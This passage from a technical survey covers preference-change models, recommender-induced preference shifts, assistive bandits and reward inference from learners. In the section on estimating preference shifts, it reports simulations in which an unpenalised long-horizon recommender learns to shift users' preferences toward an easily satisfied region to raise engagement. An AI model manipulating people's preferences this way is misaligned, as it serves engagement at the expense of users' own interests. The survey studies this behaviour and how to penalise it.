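next s = γ · s otherwise

The reward for choosing the option is b − λ · s, where b is its base reward, s is the level of satiation, and λ measures how much satiation reduces the reward.

If a service plays a song with b = 3, γ = 0.5 and λ = 3 four times in a row, the reward falls with each play. Satiation is 0 at the first play, so the reward is 3. At the second play, satiation is 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.5 and the reward is 3 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. At the third, satiation is 0.5 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75 and the reward is 0.75, and at the fourth they are 0.875 and 0.375. If the service then leaves the song out for two rounds, its reward recovers to about 2.3.

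A service that judged the song by the average of the four plays might drop a favourite. In this model b, the underlying taste, never changes, so satiation changes only the person's state.

If all songs have the same parameters, it is optimal to always play the one that is currently most enjoyable, which means playing them in rotation. With two such songs, alternating gives 3 + 3 + 2.25 + 2.25 = 10.5 over four rounds, while repeating one gives 5.6. This greedy rule can fail when songs differ. Suppose λ is 1, γ is 0.5 and the base rewards are 1.75 and 1. Over three rounds, the greedy rule can play the better song every time, for a total of 4. Playing the other song in the middle gives 4.25, because enjoyment of the better song has time to recover.

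### Memory and attraction

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, use a person's past choices as the state variable. Their memory vector records what share of those choices went to each item. After t choices, the update for the item just chosen is

next share = (t · old share + 1) / (t + 1)

and the shares of the other items shrink to make room. A preference function turns the memory into a score for each item, and the person picks from a menu with probability proportional to the scores. The function can rise or fall with an item's share, so the same framework can represent growing attachment or boredom. But the memory ignores order. Twenty jazz tracks followed by twenty pop tracks leave the same memory as the reverse, whereas in the satiation model only the recent ones would matter much.

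Because the memory is an average over the whole history, each new choice changes it less as the history grows. Someone who has picked jazz in one of four choices needs eight more jazz choices in a row to bring its share to 75%, while someone who has picked it in 100 of 400 needs 800. This also makes the person harder to study. Agarwal and Brown prove that a recommender that must observe someone at several very different memories may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of memories, even if it can dictate every choice. They therefore consider only preference functions that a recommender can learn from small variations around one memory, such as polynomials of limited degree. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023) extends the framework to other memory update rules.

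A recommender in this model has limited control over what people choose. If a listener's score for metal is always a tenth of the score for anything else, no menu of two items will get them to choose metal more than one time in eleven. Agarwal and Brown show that a recommender can still do well compared with the best of the mixes of items that are varied enough and achievable whatever the person has chosen before. Its average loss per round relative to that mix shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the loss takes about sixteen times as many rounds. They see this as an argument for variety, because a narrow range of recommendations can lead people into habits that are hard to reverse.

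In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022), recommendations act on tastes directly. A person's taste and each item are arrows of length 1 in a space of features such as genre. Affinity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and negative for dislike. After each recommendation,

new taste = taste + η · affinity · item, rescaled to length 1

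where η is the person's sensitivity. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Dean and Morgenstern took the rule from earlier work by Hązła and colleagues on the polarisation of opinions.

The table shows a listener who hears jazz in every round under each of the three models. In the memory column, the listener has already chosen jazz once and pop three times, and happens to choose jazz each time from a menu of jazz and pop. Each item's score is 0.2 plus 0.8 times its share. The attraction column starts at an angle of 60 degrees with η = 0.5.

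| Round | Satiation: reward from the song | Memory: chance of choosing jazz | Attraction: affinity for jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 43% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 55% | 0.89 |

A second listener's affinity would fall from −0.50 to −0.89 over the same four rounds, so identical recommendations can make two people's preferences diverge.

The models also differ in what they predict when a listener stops hearing jazz. Satiation wears off, but a taste that has shifted through attraction stays where it is until another recommendation moves it, and a memory dominated by jazz fades only as the listener chooses other things. A service could therefore get evidence about which process is at work by withholding an item for a while. Several processes may operate in the same person, with satiation appearing within an evening and attraction over months.

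Under the attraction rule, engagement is a poor objective because a recommender can easily achieve it by repeating any item the person likes slightly, forever. For the listener in the table, the total shortfall from perfect affinity over an unlimited future is only about 1.26, less than the shortfall from three rounds at the starting affinity. Dean and Morgenstern point out a side effect they call mode collapse. If there are fewer items than users, people with different tastes end up with the taste of whichever item the service keeps showing them.

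Dean and Morgenstern then ask how a recommender could leave tastes as they were. Mixing items can work. For example, if someone's taste lies halfway between two items, showing each half of the time balances their pulls. Repeating only the closest item would move the taste to that item and keep it there. Mixing requires a sufficiently rich catalogue, and the person's sensitivity has to decline over time, since otherwise each recommendation keeps shifting the taste. It also requires knowing the initial taste. The recommender can estimate this from the person's reactions to items, but showing the items changes the taste.

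### Does choosing something make people like it more?

In the models so far, tastes respond to consumption or exposure. Psychologists have long claimed that choosing itself also changes preferences. In the standard experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. A simple update rule for this effect adds a little to the value of the chosen item after each choice and subtracts a little from the value of the rejected one.

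In 2010, M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected that the experiment would give this result even if preferences were fixed. Ratings are noisy, so two items with the same rating are rarely liked equally. Suppose someone rates two posters 5 but values one at 5.5 and the other at 4.5. If they choose the one they prefer 80% of the time, the expected gap between the chosen and the rejected poster in the second ratings is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The choice appears to have created this gap because the first ratings were equal, but it only revealed which poster the person had liked better all along.

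Chen and Risen proved a general version of this argument and found the spread in an experiment where choosing could not have caused it. A control group that rates the items twice before choosing can correct for this problem. If preferences are fixed, this group should show the same gap of 0.6, so only a larger gap among people who chose after the first rating and before the second is evidence that choosing changed their preferences.

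Another way round the problem is to prevent existing preferences from guiding the choice. In a 2010 study by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, participants believed that they were choosing between two holiday destinations shown too briefly to read. No destinations had appeared, so the choice was effectively random. Participants still gave a higher rating afterwards to the destination they had supposedly chosen, but not when a computer had made the choice. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman of studies designed to avoid the artefact also found an effect. The objection therefore undermines much of the older evidence, and early studies probably overstated the effect, but the effect seems to be real.

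In their summary of this literature, Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes preferences most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain, and that learning and inference are part of the process. People may partly be concluding from their own choice that they must like the item. If so, an AI system would probably have more influence over someone's first choices in an unfamiliar area than over choices between things they know well. Kanwal and Tran also describe the sunk-cost effect, in which earlier investment makes people persist with a failing course of action. A meta-analysis found robust evidence for this effect in economic decisions. In such cases, past choices change later ones without necessarily making the person like the option more.

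### Estimating preference shifts before deployment

In all of these models, a researcher writes the update rule by hand. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose learning the rule from records of what a service showed people and what they picked. Before a new recommender is deployed, the learned rule would be used to predict how it would change its users.

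One approach trains a neural network to predict a probability distribution over a user's next preferences from that user's history. Because preferences cannot be observed, an assumed choice model, a form of Boltzmann choice, converts the predicted preferences into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until these predictions match the user's real choices. Researchers can then evaluate a new recommender by simulation. The network predicts the user's preferences, the new recommender produces a list of items, and the choice model simulates a choice from the list. The simulated choice is added to the history, and the cycle repeats.

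Next, Carroll and colleagues need a way of deciding which predicted changes should cause concern. They use two baselines that they consider fairly safe. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is what they call natural preference shifts, the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that shows random items. They then ask how much the user would have valued the items actually chosen if they had held the baseline preferences instead. The penalised objective adds the three values together:

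value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under natural preferences

The weights are adjustable but equal in the experiments. A recommender that changes its users' preferences so that they love what it shows them scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

In the experiment, Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Most started near 130 degrees. At each step, users tended to adopt preferences that they expected the coming recommendations to satisfy, while also giving weight to the preferences they already had. They predicted those recommendations by cubing the proportions in the current list, which exaggerated whatever was common in it. A list with 60% jazz and 40% pop would lead a user to expect about 77% jazz. The simulation also made choices less random around 80 degrees and especially around 270.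 Users with preferences in those areas were easier to satisfy, which gave a recommender an incentive to move people to 270 degrees.

They compared myopic recommenders, which maximise only the immediate score, with recommenders trained by reinforcement learning over a longer horizon. With access to the true simulated users, the average totals over an interaction were:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
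|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement and drove users to one small region of the circle. Judged by their initial preferences, what they consumed there had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which seems more than the "slight expense" that Carroll and colleagues describe. The improvement in the last two columns is partly expected, because training rewarded exactly those quantities. It shows that a recommender can learn to respect the baselines, but not that this makes users better off.

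In the harder test, Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders using only the learned model, which they had trained on 7,500 simulated interactions of ten steps each. When they checked these recommenders against the true simulated users, the penalised one again did far better on the combined score, 15.5 against 3.4. But the learned model overestimated the value of the recommender that shifted users most, the unpenalised long-horizon one in the table. It estimated that recommender's value under natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a developer who used such estimates to decide whether a single recommender was safe enough could easily be misled.

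Carroll and colleagues used simulated users because checking the estimates required knowing the true preferences, which no dataset of real people contains. They acknowledge that real preferences may change in more complicated ways, and that they designed the environment to reward manipulation. The method also depends on the assumed choice model. A moderately wrong model did little harm in their tests, and a worse one could be detected because it predicted choices badly. But different beliefs about preferences can imply exactly the same choices, so if real users were bored, or had simply learned more about jazz, the network could record either as a change in preference.

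Choosing a baseline is a problem even with a perfect model. If the baseline is a person's initial preferences, everything they come to enjoy counts as a deviation, including tastes they are glad to have acquired. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and say that they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static. They would like to know how preferences would develop in someone who could see all the available content and had full control over the process. No such person exists, so they use random recommendations as a stand-in.

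Random recommendations are not a neutral baseline either. If 70% of a catalogue is pop, a random recommender shows mostly pop, and the "natural" change will reflect what the service licensed. In the simulation, the random recommender also moved users, mostly towards 80 degrees. Dean and Morgenstern report a proof by Hązła and colleagues that, under the attraction rule, a population receiving the same randomly chosen content almost surely polarises in the long run. A penalty for departing from the random baseline would then discourage a recommender from preventing the polarisation. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete and suggest treating a large deviation as a reason to investigate. Someone then has to decide whether the change was legitimate, which cannot be determined from a model of preference dynamics.

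## Helping a person who is still learning what they want

If a person's tastes stay fixed while they learn what those tastes are, one option is best for them, though they haven't found it yet. An assistant therefore doesn't have to decide which version of the person to serve. It could help them find the best option sooner, but it has to rely on their choices, which reflect only what they have learned so far.

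*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that helps someone organise a desk. The person is still trying out arrangements, so a robot that treats each one as a settled preference will misjudge what they want. A robot that allows for the experimenting could also propose an arrangement the person would never have tried, perhaps one better for their posture.

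### One round of the assistive bandit

The model adds an assistant to the standard multi-armed bandit, in which each option has a fixed but unknown average reward. Every round has three steps:

1. The person requests an option, based on the options played so far and the rewards they brought.
2. The assistant sees the request and plays either that option or a different one.
3. The person sees which option was played and receives the reward. The assistant never sees the reward.

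At the start, neither the person nor the assistant knows which option is best. In a standard assistance game the person knows this, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) keeps that assumption but lets the assistant see the reward.

In this setting, regret takes the form

regret after T rounds = Σ (μ* − μ(a))

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, μ(a) is the average reward of the option played, and the sum runs over the T rounds. Chan and colleagues call a person and assistant consistent if their average regret per round falls to zero in the long run.

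### Copying a learner's mistake

Suppose someone orders lunch through an assistant every day. Her usual restaurant sends a good meal 45% of the time, and she knows this. A new restaurant would send a good meal 70% of the time, but she has never tried it. She estimates its rate as

(good meals + 1) / (meals + 2)

which is 1/2 before the first order. She is a greedy learner, meaning that she always requests whatever currently looks best. On the first day she therefore requests the new restaurant, because 0.5 is more than 0.45.

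If the meal is bad, which happens with probability 0.3, her estimate falls to 1/3 and she goes back to her usual restaurant. She only learns about the new restaurant by eating its food, so her estimate stays there and she never requests the new restaurant again.

Now suppose the assistant plays whichever option she has requested most often, and settles ties in favour of her latest request. On the second day each restaurant has one request, so the assistant orders from the usual one, and it does the same every day after that. The expected loss from this one piece of bad luck is

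0.3 × (0.7 − 0.45) = 0.075 good meals a day

or about 27 a year. Longer runs of bad luck can also trap them, so the true figure is higher. After a year the record shows 364 requests for the usual restaurant and one for the new one. A static human model treats this as overwhelming evidence of what she likes, although all 364 requests follow from a single bad meal.

The same assistant works very well for someone who already knows what they like and only slips occasionally, because the slips average out over time. If such a person requests the better restaurant 80% of the time, independently each day, a bound proved by Chan and colleagues (Proposition 1) limits the total expected loss to 1.25 good meals, however many years the arrangement lasts. With the greedy learner, whose mistakes affect which evidence she collects next, the expected loss passes 1.25 meals by day 18.

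Proposition 4 in the paper gives the general result for a greedy learner who has one option of known value and one of unknown value, helped by an assistant that plays the most frequent request. For some reward values, there is a positive probability that both settle on the known option even though the other is better. Once they have settled on it in the same round, they never leave it, so the average regret doesn't fall to zero.

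Psychologists call a similar trap the hot stove effect. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* traces the name to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and never sat on any stove lid again, even a cold one. The effect is strongest for risky options, because they produce very bad first experiences more often than safe options with the same average. According to *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, a standard model of trial-and-error learning with Boltzmann choice predicts the trap when people weight recent experience heavily, when β is large, or both. In a static model, a large β means that a person chooses reliably, but a learner with a large β may have given up on an option too early.

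### Scheduled exploration

Proposition 2 describes how an assistant can free a trapped learner without knowing which option is better. The assistant reserves certain rounds for trying each option, whatever the person requests. These rounds never stop but become rarer, so their share of all rounds approaches zero. In every other round, the assistant plays the option the person has requested most often.

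In the lunch example, the assistant could order from the new restaurant on days that are square numbers (4, 9, 16, 25 and so on). If the meal on day 4 is good, which has a 70% probability, her estimate rises from 1/3 to 2/4. That is above 0.45, so she requests the new restaurant on day 5. By day 6 she has requested each restaurant three times, and the assistant breaks the tie in favor of her latest request and switches to the new restaurant. If the meal on day 4 is bad, she needs more scheduled meals before she changes her mind, but these continue indefinitely.

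The proof requires only that the person requests the option with the best record more often than any other. The assistant explores the options and relies on the person to judge them.

The schedule leaves the person worse off if she was right all along. If the new restaurant were good only 20% of the time, 18 scheduled meals in the first year would leave her with about 4.5 fewer good ones. Consistency is also a weak guarantee, because it doesn't limit how slowly the average loss falls. With this schedule, the total loss can grow with the square root of time, whereas with the best bandit strategies it grows logarithmically.

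Replacing someone's lunch order without asking may also annoy them, which the model doesn't account for. Giving them information is a milder option. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* lists feedback about the outcomes of forgone choices among the factors that affect whether the hot stove effect occurs. The assistant might tell them that a colleague with similar tastes enjoyed the new restaurant. But this is evidence about the colleague's tastes, so its value depends on how similar the two people really are.

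### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

Chan and colleagues found that people who learn better on their own don't always do better with an assistant. They considered a person who follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, which means requesting the same option again after a good result and a different one at random after a bad result.

This is a poor way to choose lunch. With the two restaurants above, the person would eat at the better one only about 65% of the time and lose about 0.088 good meals a day. They would never improve, because the rule uses only the latest meal.

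But the assistant can tell from each request how the last meal went. If it ordered from the new restaurant yesterday, a request for the same restaurant today means the meal was good, and a request for a different one means it was bad. The assistant therefore has the same information as if it had received the rewards, and can run any bandit strategy, including the best one. Proposition 5 states that when rewards are either good or bad, an assistant can match the lowest regret possible for someone who sees the rewards directly.

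A more careful learner's choices reveal less about each experience. Someone who has eaten at a restaurant two hundred times won't change their request after one more bad meal, so the assistant can't tell that the meal was bad. A person who pressed one button after good meals and another after bad ones would be as helpful to the assistant as someone following win-stay-lose-shift, even though the button presses aren't choices about what to eat. This suggests that asking for ratings may help more than finding cleverer ways to draw inferences from choices, at least if people can rate their experiences accurately.

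Proposition 6 gives a lower limit on how much the requests have to reveal. If the assistant plays a wrong option with probability at most f, then

information in the requests about the best option ≥ (1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

where N is the number of options and the information is in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For four options and an error rate of 10%, the requests must carry at least 0.8 bits. For 1,000 options they must carry about 8, so if each experience is just good or bad, the person needs at least eight experiences.

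That number is a minimum, and in practice it will usually be larger. The assistant also can't learn more from the requests than the person has learned from experience. An assistant that always plays its current best guess gives the person too little experience of the other options, and Chan and colleagues conclude that it cannot achieve logarithmic regret.

### What the trained assistants did

The theorems show that good assistants exist, but not how to build one for a particular kind of learner. Chan and colleagues used reinforcement learning with simulated people to train recurrent neural networks, which can carry information from one round to the next. Each game had four options and lasted 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 or 0, and its probability of giving 1 was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of the game. Training used the simulated rewards, but during play each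 network received only the requests and the options played.

There were five kinds of simulated learner:

- An epsilon-greedy learner requests the option with the best record, except that 10% of the time it picks at random.
- Win-stay-lose-shift works as above.
- Thompson sampling requests each option with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far.
- The upper credible limit rule is a noisy strategy that other researchers had proposed as a model of how people play bandit games.
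- The Gittins index is an optimal strategy for a closely related problem with no final round.

With an assistant trained for it, win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. The assistant raised its reward by 3.75, which implies a regret of about 7.3 without help. In theory the assisted version could have matched the optimum, and Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to imperfect training.

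They also measured, for twelve variants of these learners, how much the first five requests revealed about the best option. Regret with assistance tended to be lower when the requests revealed more (a correlation of −0.82). Learners who behaved less randomly were generally easier to help.

In another version of the game, the assistant moves first in each round and either plays an option itself or lets the person choose. It can learn about the person only by letting them choose. The trained assistants first played all the options about equally, so that the person could form good estimates. Then they let the person choose and observed. In the final rounds, they played the option that the person's choices suggested was best. Assistants trained for someone who already knew their preferences skipped the first phase, since that person had nothing to learn from it.

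Win-stay-lose-shift was less attractive in this version because the person's choices took effect whenever the assistant observed them. A choice that was informative but bad therefore lowered the reward.

### Observing without intervening

Some systems can observe a learner but cannot influence the learner's choices. Chan and colleagues call the task of inferring the rewards from those choices alone the inverse bandit. They compared two observers after five choices. One used the correct model of the learner, and the other used a static model, which assumed that the person already knew the rewards but sometimes made mistakes. The score was the log of the probability density that the observer assigned to the true rewards, and an observer that ignored the choices would score 0. For the epsilon-greedy learner, the correct model scored 0.49 and the static model scored −0.23. The static model also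 scored below zero for learners using Thompson sampling or the upper credible limit, although the correct model scored barely above zero for them.

Over a longer period, the point at which a learner gives up on an option can show how bad it is, since people usually drop a terrible option quickly and a slightly inferior one slowly. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, built estimators on this idea and recovered rewards from the choices of a single simulated learner. They also proved a limit. If the learner tries an option n times on average, no method can guarantee an expected error below

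1 / (16 · √n)

for that option's average reward. Halving this minimum error takes four times as many tries, and good learners soon stop trying bad options. A typical efficient learner tries a bad option a number of times proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million then only doubles n and reduces the limit by about 30%.

Some learners reveal almost nothing about how good the options are. Guo and colleagues describe a learner who tries options at random for a fixed period and then always picks the one that did best. An observer can tell which option did best, but not by how much.

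Their estimators also require the observer to know the learner's exact algorithm. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, relax this requirement and try to recover a different quantity, the learner's current beliefs about how far each option falls short of the best. They argue that, without additional information, an observer can learn nothing else about the rewards from the actions of someone who is still learning. For the woman ordering lunch, a perfect version of this method would recover her estimate of 1/3 for the new restaurant. The assistant would understand why she avoids it, but not know that she would like it.

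The method works only while the learner is exploring, because once they almost always pick the same option, very different beliefs about the other options produce the same behaviour. The method also needs a good estimate of how likely the learner was to pick each option at a given moment. In one set of simulations, Petriconi and colleagues estimated these probabilities by holding them fixed for batches of 500 to 2,000 choices. Few people make the same decision 500 times without learning from it, so applying the method to people would require a different way of estimating the probabilities.

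### The cost of a wrong learning model

A developer who trains an assistant on simulated learners has to guess how real people learn. Chan and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong guess by pairing each assistant with every kind of simulated person. The table shows the average reward gained or lost over 50 rounds compared with no assistance. Each column represents an assistant trained for one kind of person. "Knows preferences" means someone who knows the best option but picks at random 10% of the time.

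| Actual person | Epsilon-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index | Knows preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
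| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Knows preferences | +0.24 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.28 | −3.09 | +1.46 |

The static assumption did the most damage to the epsilon-greedy learner, who gained 2.13 with an assistant built for that kind of learner and lost 3.95 with one that assumed settled preferences. Four of the five learners would have done better with no assistant than with the static one. The opposite mistake usually did little harm, since someone who knew their preferences still gained from four of the five assistants built for learners.

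The choice of learning model also matters. In the 20 cases where the assistant expected the wrong kind of learner, the person did better than with the static assistant in 16, but better than with no help at all in only nine. The assistant trained for epsilon-greedy learners was the safest choice, since it helped everyone except the Gittins player. That player was already close to optimal, and every assistant made its results worse, including the one trained for it.

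Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, had more encouraging results in a task where simulated people learn to move around a small grid. The observer had to work out which of 25 reward functions a person was using, so a blind guess would be right 4% of the time. An observer who treated a learner as static gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. An observer who knew the person was learning often gave it 20% or more, despite having one setting of the learning rule wrong.

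The two results are compatible, because the wrong models in the grid task were close variants of the right one, whereas Chan and colleagues' learners followed quite different strategies. A roughly correct model of how people learn may therefore be good enough, but it is not enough to know only that they learn. Giles and Chan also found that the static observer did worst on the earliest demonstrations and improved as the learner settled down. They take this to support the common approach of letting people practise before data collection starts.

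Even a correct model of a person's errors can lead to unhelpful corrections. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a person who gives too much weight to losses and to unlikely events. The assistant was given the exact settings of this bias and could observe what kind of reward each round brought, but not its value to the person. When the risky option was better, assistance raised the average return from 82.0 to 84.1, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safe option was better, the bias already pushed the person towards it, and correcting the bias lowered the average return from 161.4 to 159.2.

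### Experiments with people

All of these learners are simulated, which Chan and colleagues name as a major limitation. Real people may explore in ways that none of the five strategies captures. For instance, *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* found that people tend to avoid the options they know least about when their overall uncertainty is high, and it attributes this to saving mental effort.

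The closest experiment with people is slightly older than the assistive bandit and shares two of its authors. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, had 52 online participants play games of 30 pulls on six slot machines. In each round the participant named a machine, saw which one an algorithm suggested, and then made a final choice. The algorithm could see the rewards but couldn't override the participant's choice.

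The results support the claim that a better player is not necessarily a better assistant. A standard algorithm called UCB had an average regret of 23 when playing alone, compared with 36 for a mostly greedy algorithm, but people did about equally well with either. A version of UCB that explores less towards the end of the game had a regret of 22 alone, only one point better than the original. But people paired with it did six points better than people paired with the original, and better than the algorithm did alone.

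Participants rarely switched to the algorithm's suggestion immediately, doing so in about 4% of rounds, or roughly once per game. But the suggestions affected what they chose later. Without help, people took 5.4 pulls on average to try a machine that the modified UCB would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when they could see its suggestions. An assistant that can only suggest may therefore still get people to explore, with some delay. Proposition 2's guarantee doesn't carry over directly to such an assistant, because the proposition assumes that the assistant can impose a trial whenever the schedule requires one.

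Pandya and colleagues also found two styles of play. Of the 52 participants, 21 explored first and then settled on one or two machines, while 31 kept exploring at about the same rate throughout. In the first group, 57% got their best score with the modified UCB, compared with 16% in the second. The second group more often did best with the mostly greedy algorithm. People may do better with an assistant whose strategy resembles their own, but the researchers sorted participants into the groups by hand after seeing how they played, so the idea still needs to be tested on new participants.

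A larger experiment, reported in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), had participants fight simulated wildfires while an AI system limited which actions they could choose from. They scored higher than both people playing alone and the system's own AI agent. The method includes setting how much choice to leave people, so it falls between suggesting actions and overriding people's decisions.

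In both experiments the points were the same for everyone, so participants were learning how a game worked, not what they liked. An experiment on preferences would need another way to find out which option was best for each person, perhaps by having them try every option at the end. The assistive bandit also leaves out things that matter outside a game. The value of its options doesn't depend on what happened before, whereas the value of lunch depends on whether the person has already eaten. Its simulated people never form an opinion of the assistant, but a real person who noticed the substitutions might start making requests strategically. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since proved guarantees for more general learners in changing situations, but they too keep the true reward function fixed. Assistance games in which preferences change require a different kind of planning.

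## Inferring goals from someone whose behaviour is improving

While someone is learning a task, the direction in which their behaviour changes can reveal a goal that their behaviour at any one moment would not. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver learning a new circuit. Suppose she takes the corners very close to the barrier on her first laps. A static model of those laps would infer that she doesn't mind the risk. But if she keeps a little further from the barrier on every lap, she more likely dislikes the risk and started out driving badly.

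Watching an expert has a different drawback. An expert rarely goes near the barrier, so an observer can't tell how bad the expert thinks hitting it would be. Infinitely many reward functions fit the same optimal behaviour, including one that gives every outcome a score of zero. A learner's mistakes and corrections can rule many of them out. Guo and colleagues recount that when Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether an observer could work out the reward function during learning instead of afterwards.

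To infer a learner's goal, the observer needs an update rule that links the goal to the change in behaviour. The main methods assume different rules.

### Working back from one improvement

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, start with an observer who knows two successive policies of the same learner. The observer also knows how actions lead from one situation to the next, how much weight the learner gives to future rewards (γ), and how much randomness it keeps in its choices (α). The assumed update rule is

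new policy(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner would expect from taking action a in situation s and following its old policy after that, including a bonus for keeping its choices varied. This is Boltzmann choice with β = 1/α, applied to long-run consequences. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = α · ln new policy(a | s) + α · γ · D

where D is the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the old and new policies in the next situation. The recovered reward can differ from the true one, but only by amounts that cancel out over time, so both have the same best policy.

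For one-off choices, such as which song to play, γ is zero and the last term disappears. The formula then uses only the new policy and reduces to a static Boltzmann model. Under the improvement rule, the learner already knows how rewarding each immediate outcome is and is only learning how to plan. The rule therefore suits someone learning a board game better than someone finding out whether they like jazz.

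Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula on a small grid where a simulated learner had to find a route. A policy of random moves scored −19.7, and one improvement raised that to 0.72. From these two poor policies, the observer recovered a reward function whose best policy scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

In a harder version, the observer saw only 1,000 moves from each policy and assumed that α was 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. Some learners also used a different update rule from the one the observer assumed.

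| Learner's actual update rule | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed rule | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in three of the four cases, so the method worked despite some error in both the rule and α. The difference with Q-learning was smaller than the variation between runs.

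The results on simulated robots were mixed. On a scale where 0 is the first policy the observer saw and 1 is the last, the observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three robots. These scores are less impressive than they look, because Jacq and colleagues stopped observing before the learners had reached their best. On the fourth robot, called Hopper, the observer scored −0.99, far worse than the learner's first observed policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that Hopper fell over so often in early training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was a goal, but they did not test this. A person who keeps making the same beginner's mistake could similarly mislead an observer.

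### Following the gradient

Ramponi and colleagues object that the rule in *Learning from a Learner* requires every new policy to be better than the last, whereas people often get worse before they get better. They assume instead that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. A step in that direction can still overshoot and make performance worse. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which gives

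change in policy = learning rate × G × weights

where G records how much each feature would change if the learner adjusted each part of the policy. An observer who knows G, the learning rate and the change in policy can find the weights by ordinary least squares.

Suppose the driver has two habits, how late she brakes and how close she drives to the barrier. Braking one unit later saves 2 seconds and adds 1 unit of risk. Driving one unit closer saves 1 second and adds 3 units of risk. Her learning rate is 0.1. After a practice session she brakes 0.1 units later and drives 0.2 units further from the barrier, so

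0.1 × (2 · time weight + 1 · risk weight) = 0.1

0.1 × (1 · time weight + 3 · risk weight) = −0.2

The solution is a time weight of 1 and a risk weight of −1. She would give up one second to avoid one unit of risk, even if she still drives closer to the barrier than most people.

If the observer wrongly thinks her learning rate is 0.2, both inferred weights are half as large, but their ratio and the best way to drive stay the same. If her learning rate varies between sessions and the observer treats it as constant, the ratio can also be wrong. Ramponi and colleagues therefore estimate the learning rates as well, alternating between rates and weights until both stop changing. This recovers only the relative sizes of the weights, because doubling every rate and halving every weight would predict the same changes.

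A wrong update rule can cause larger errors than a wrong learning rate. If the driver moved away from the barrier only because an instructor told her to, the calculation would attribute the instructor's caution to her. The method also works only while the driver is still learning. Once she has found her best line, her habits stop changing, and weights of zero would explain the lack of change equally well.

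In a grid with five kinds of terrain, the observer could recover the weights from a single learning step when it had a good estimate of G. With a poor estimate, more steps helped. Ramponi and colleagues then tested their method on four kinds of learner, only one of which explicitly followed the gradient, and it recovered the weights for all four. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the gradient learner and needed more steps on two of the others.

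Ramponi and colleagues also succeeded on Hopper, but the comparison was uneven. They gave their method two well-chosen features, distance moved and effort spent, while the competing method had to learn its reward function with a neural network. They cite research suggesting that people learn somewhat like gradient methods, but all the learners in their experiments were simulated.

### When the observer sees only behaviour

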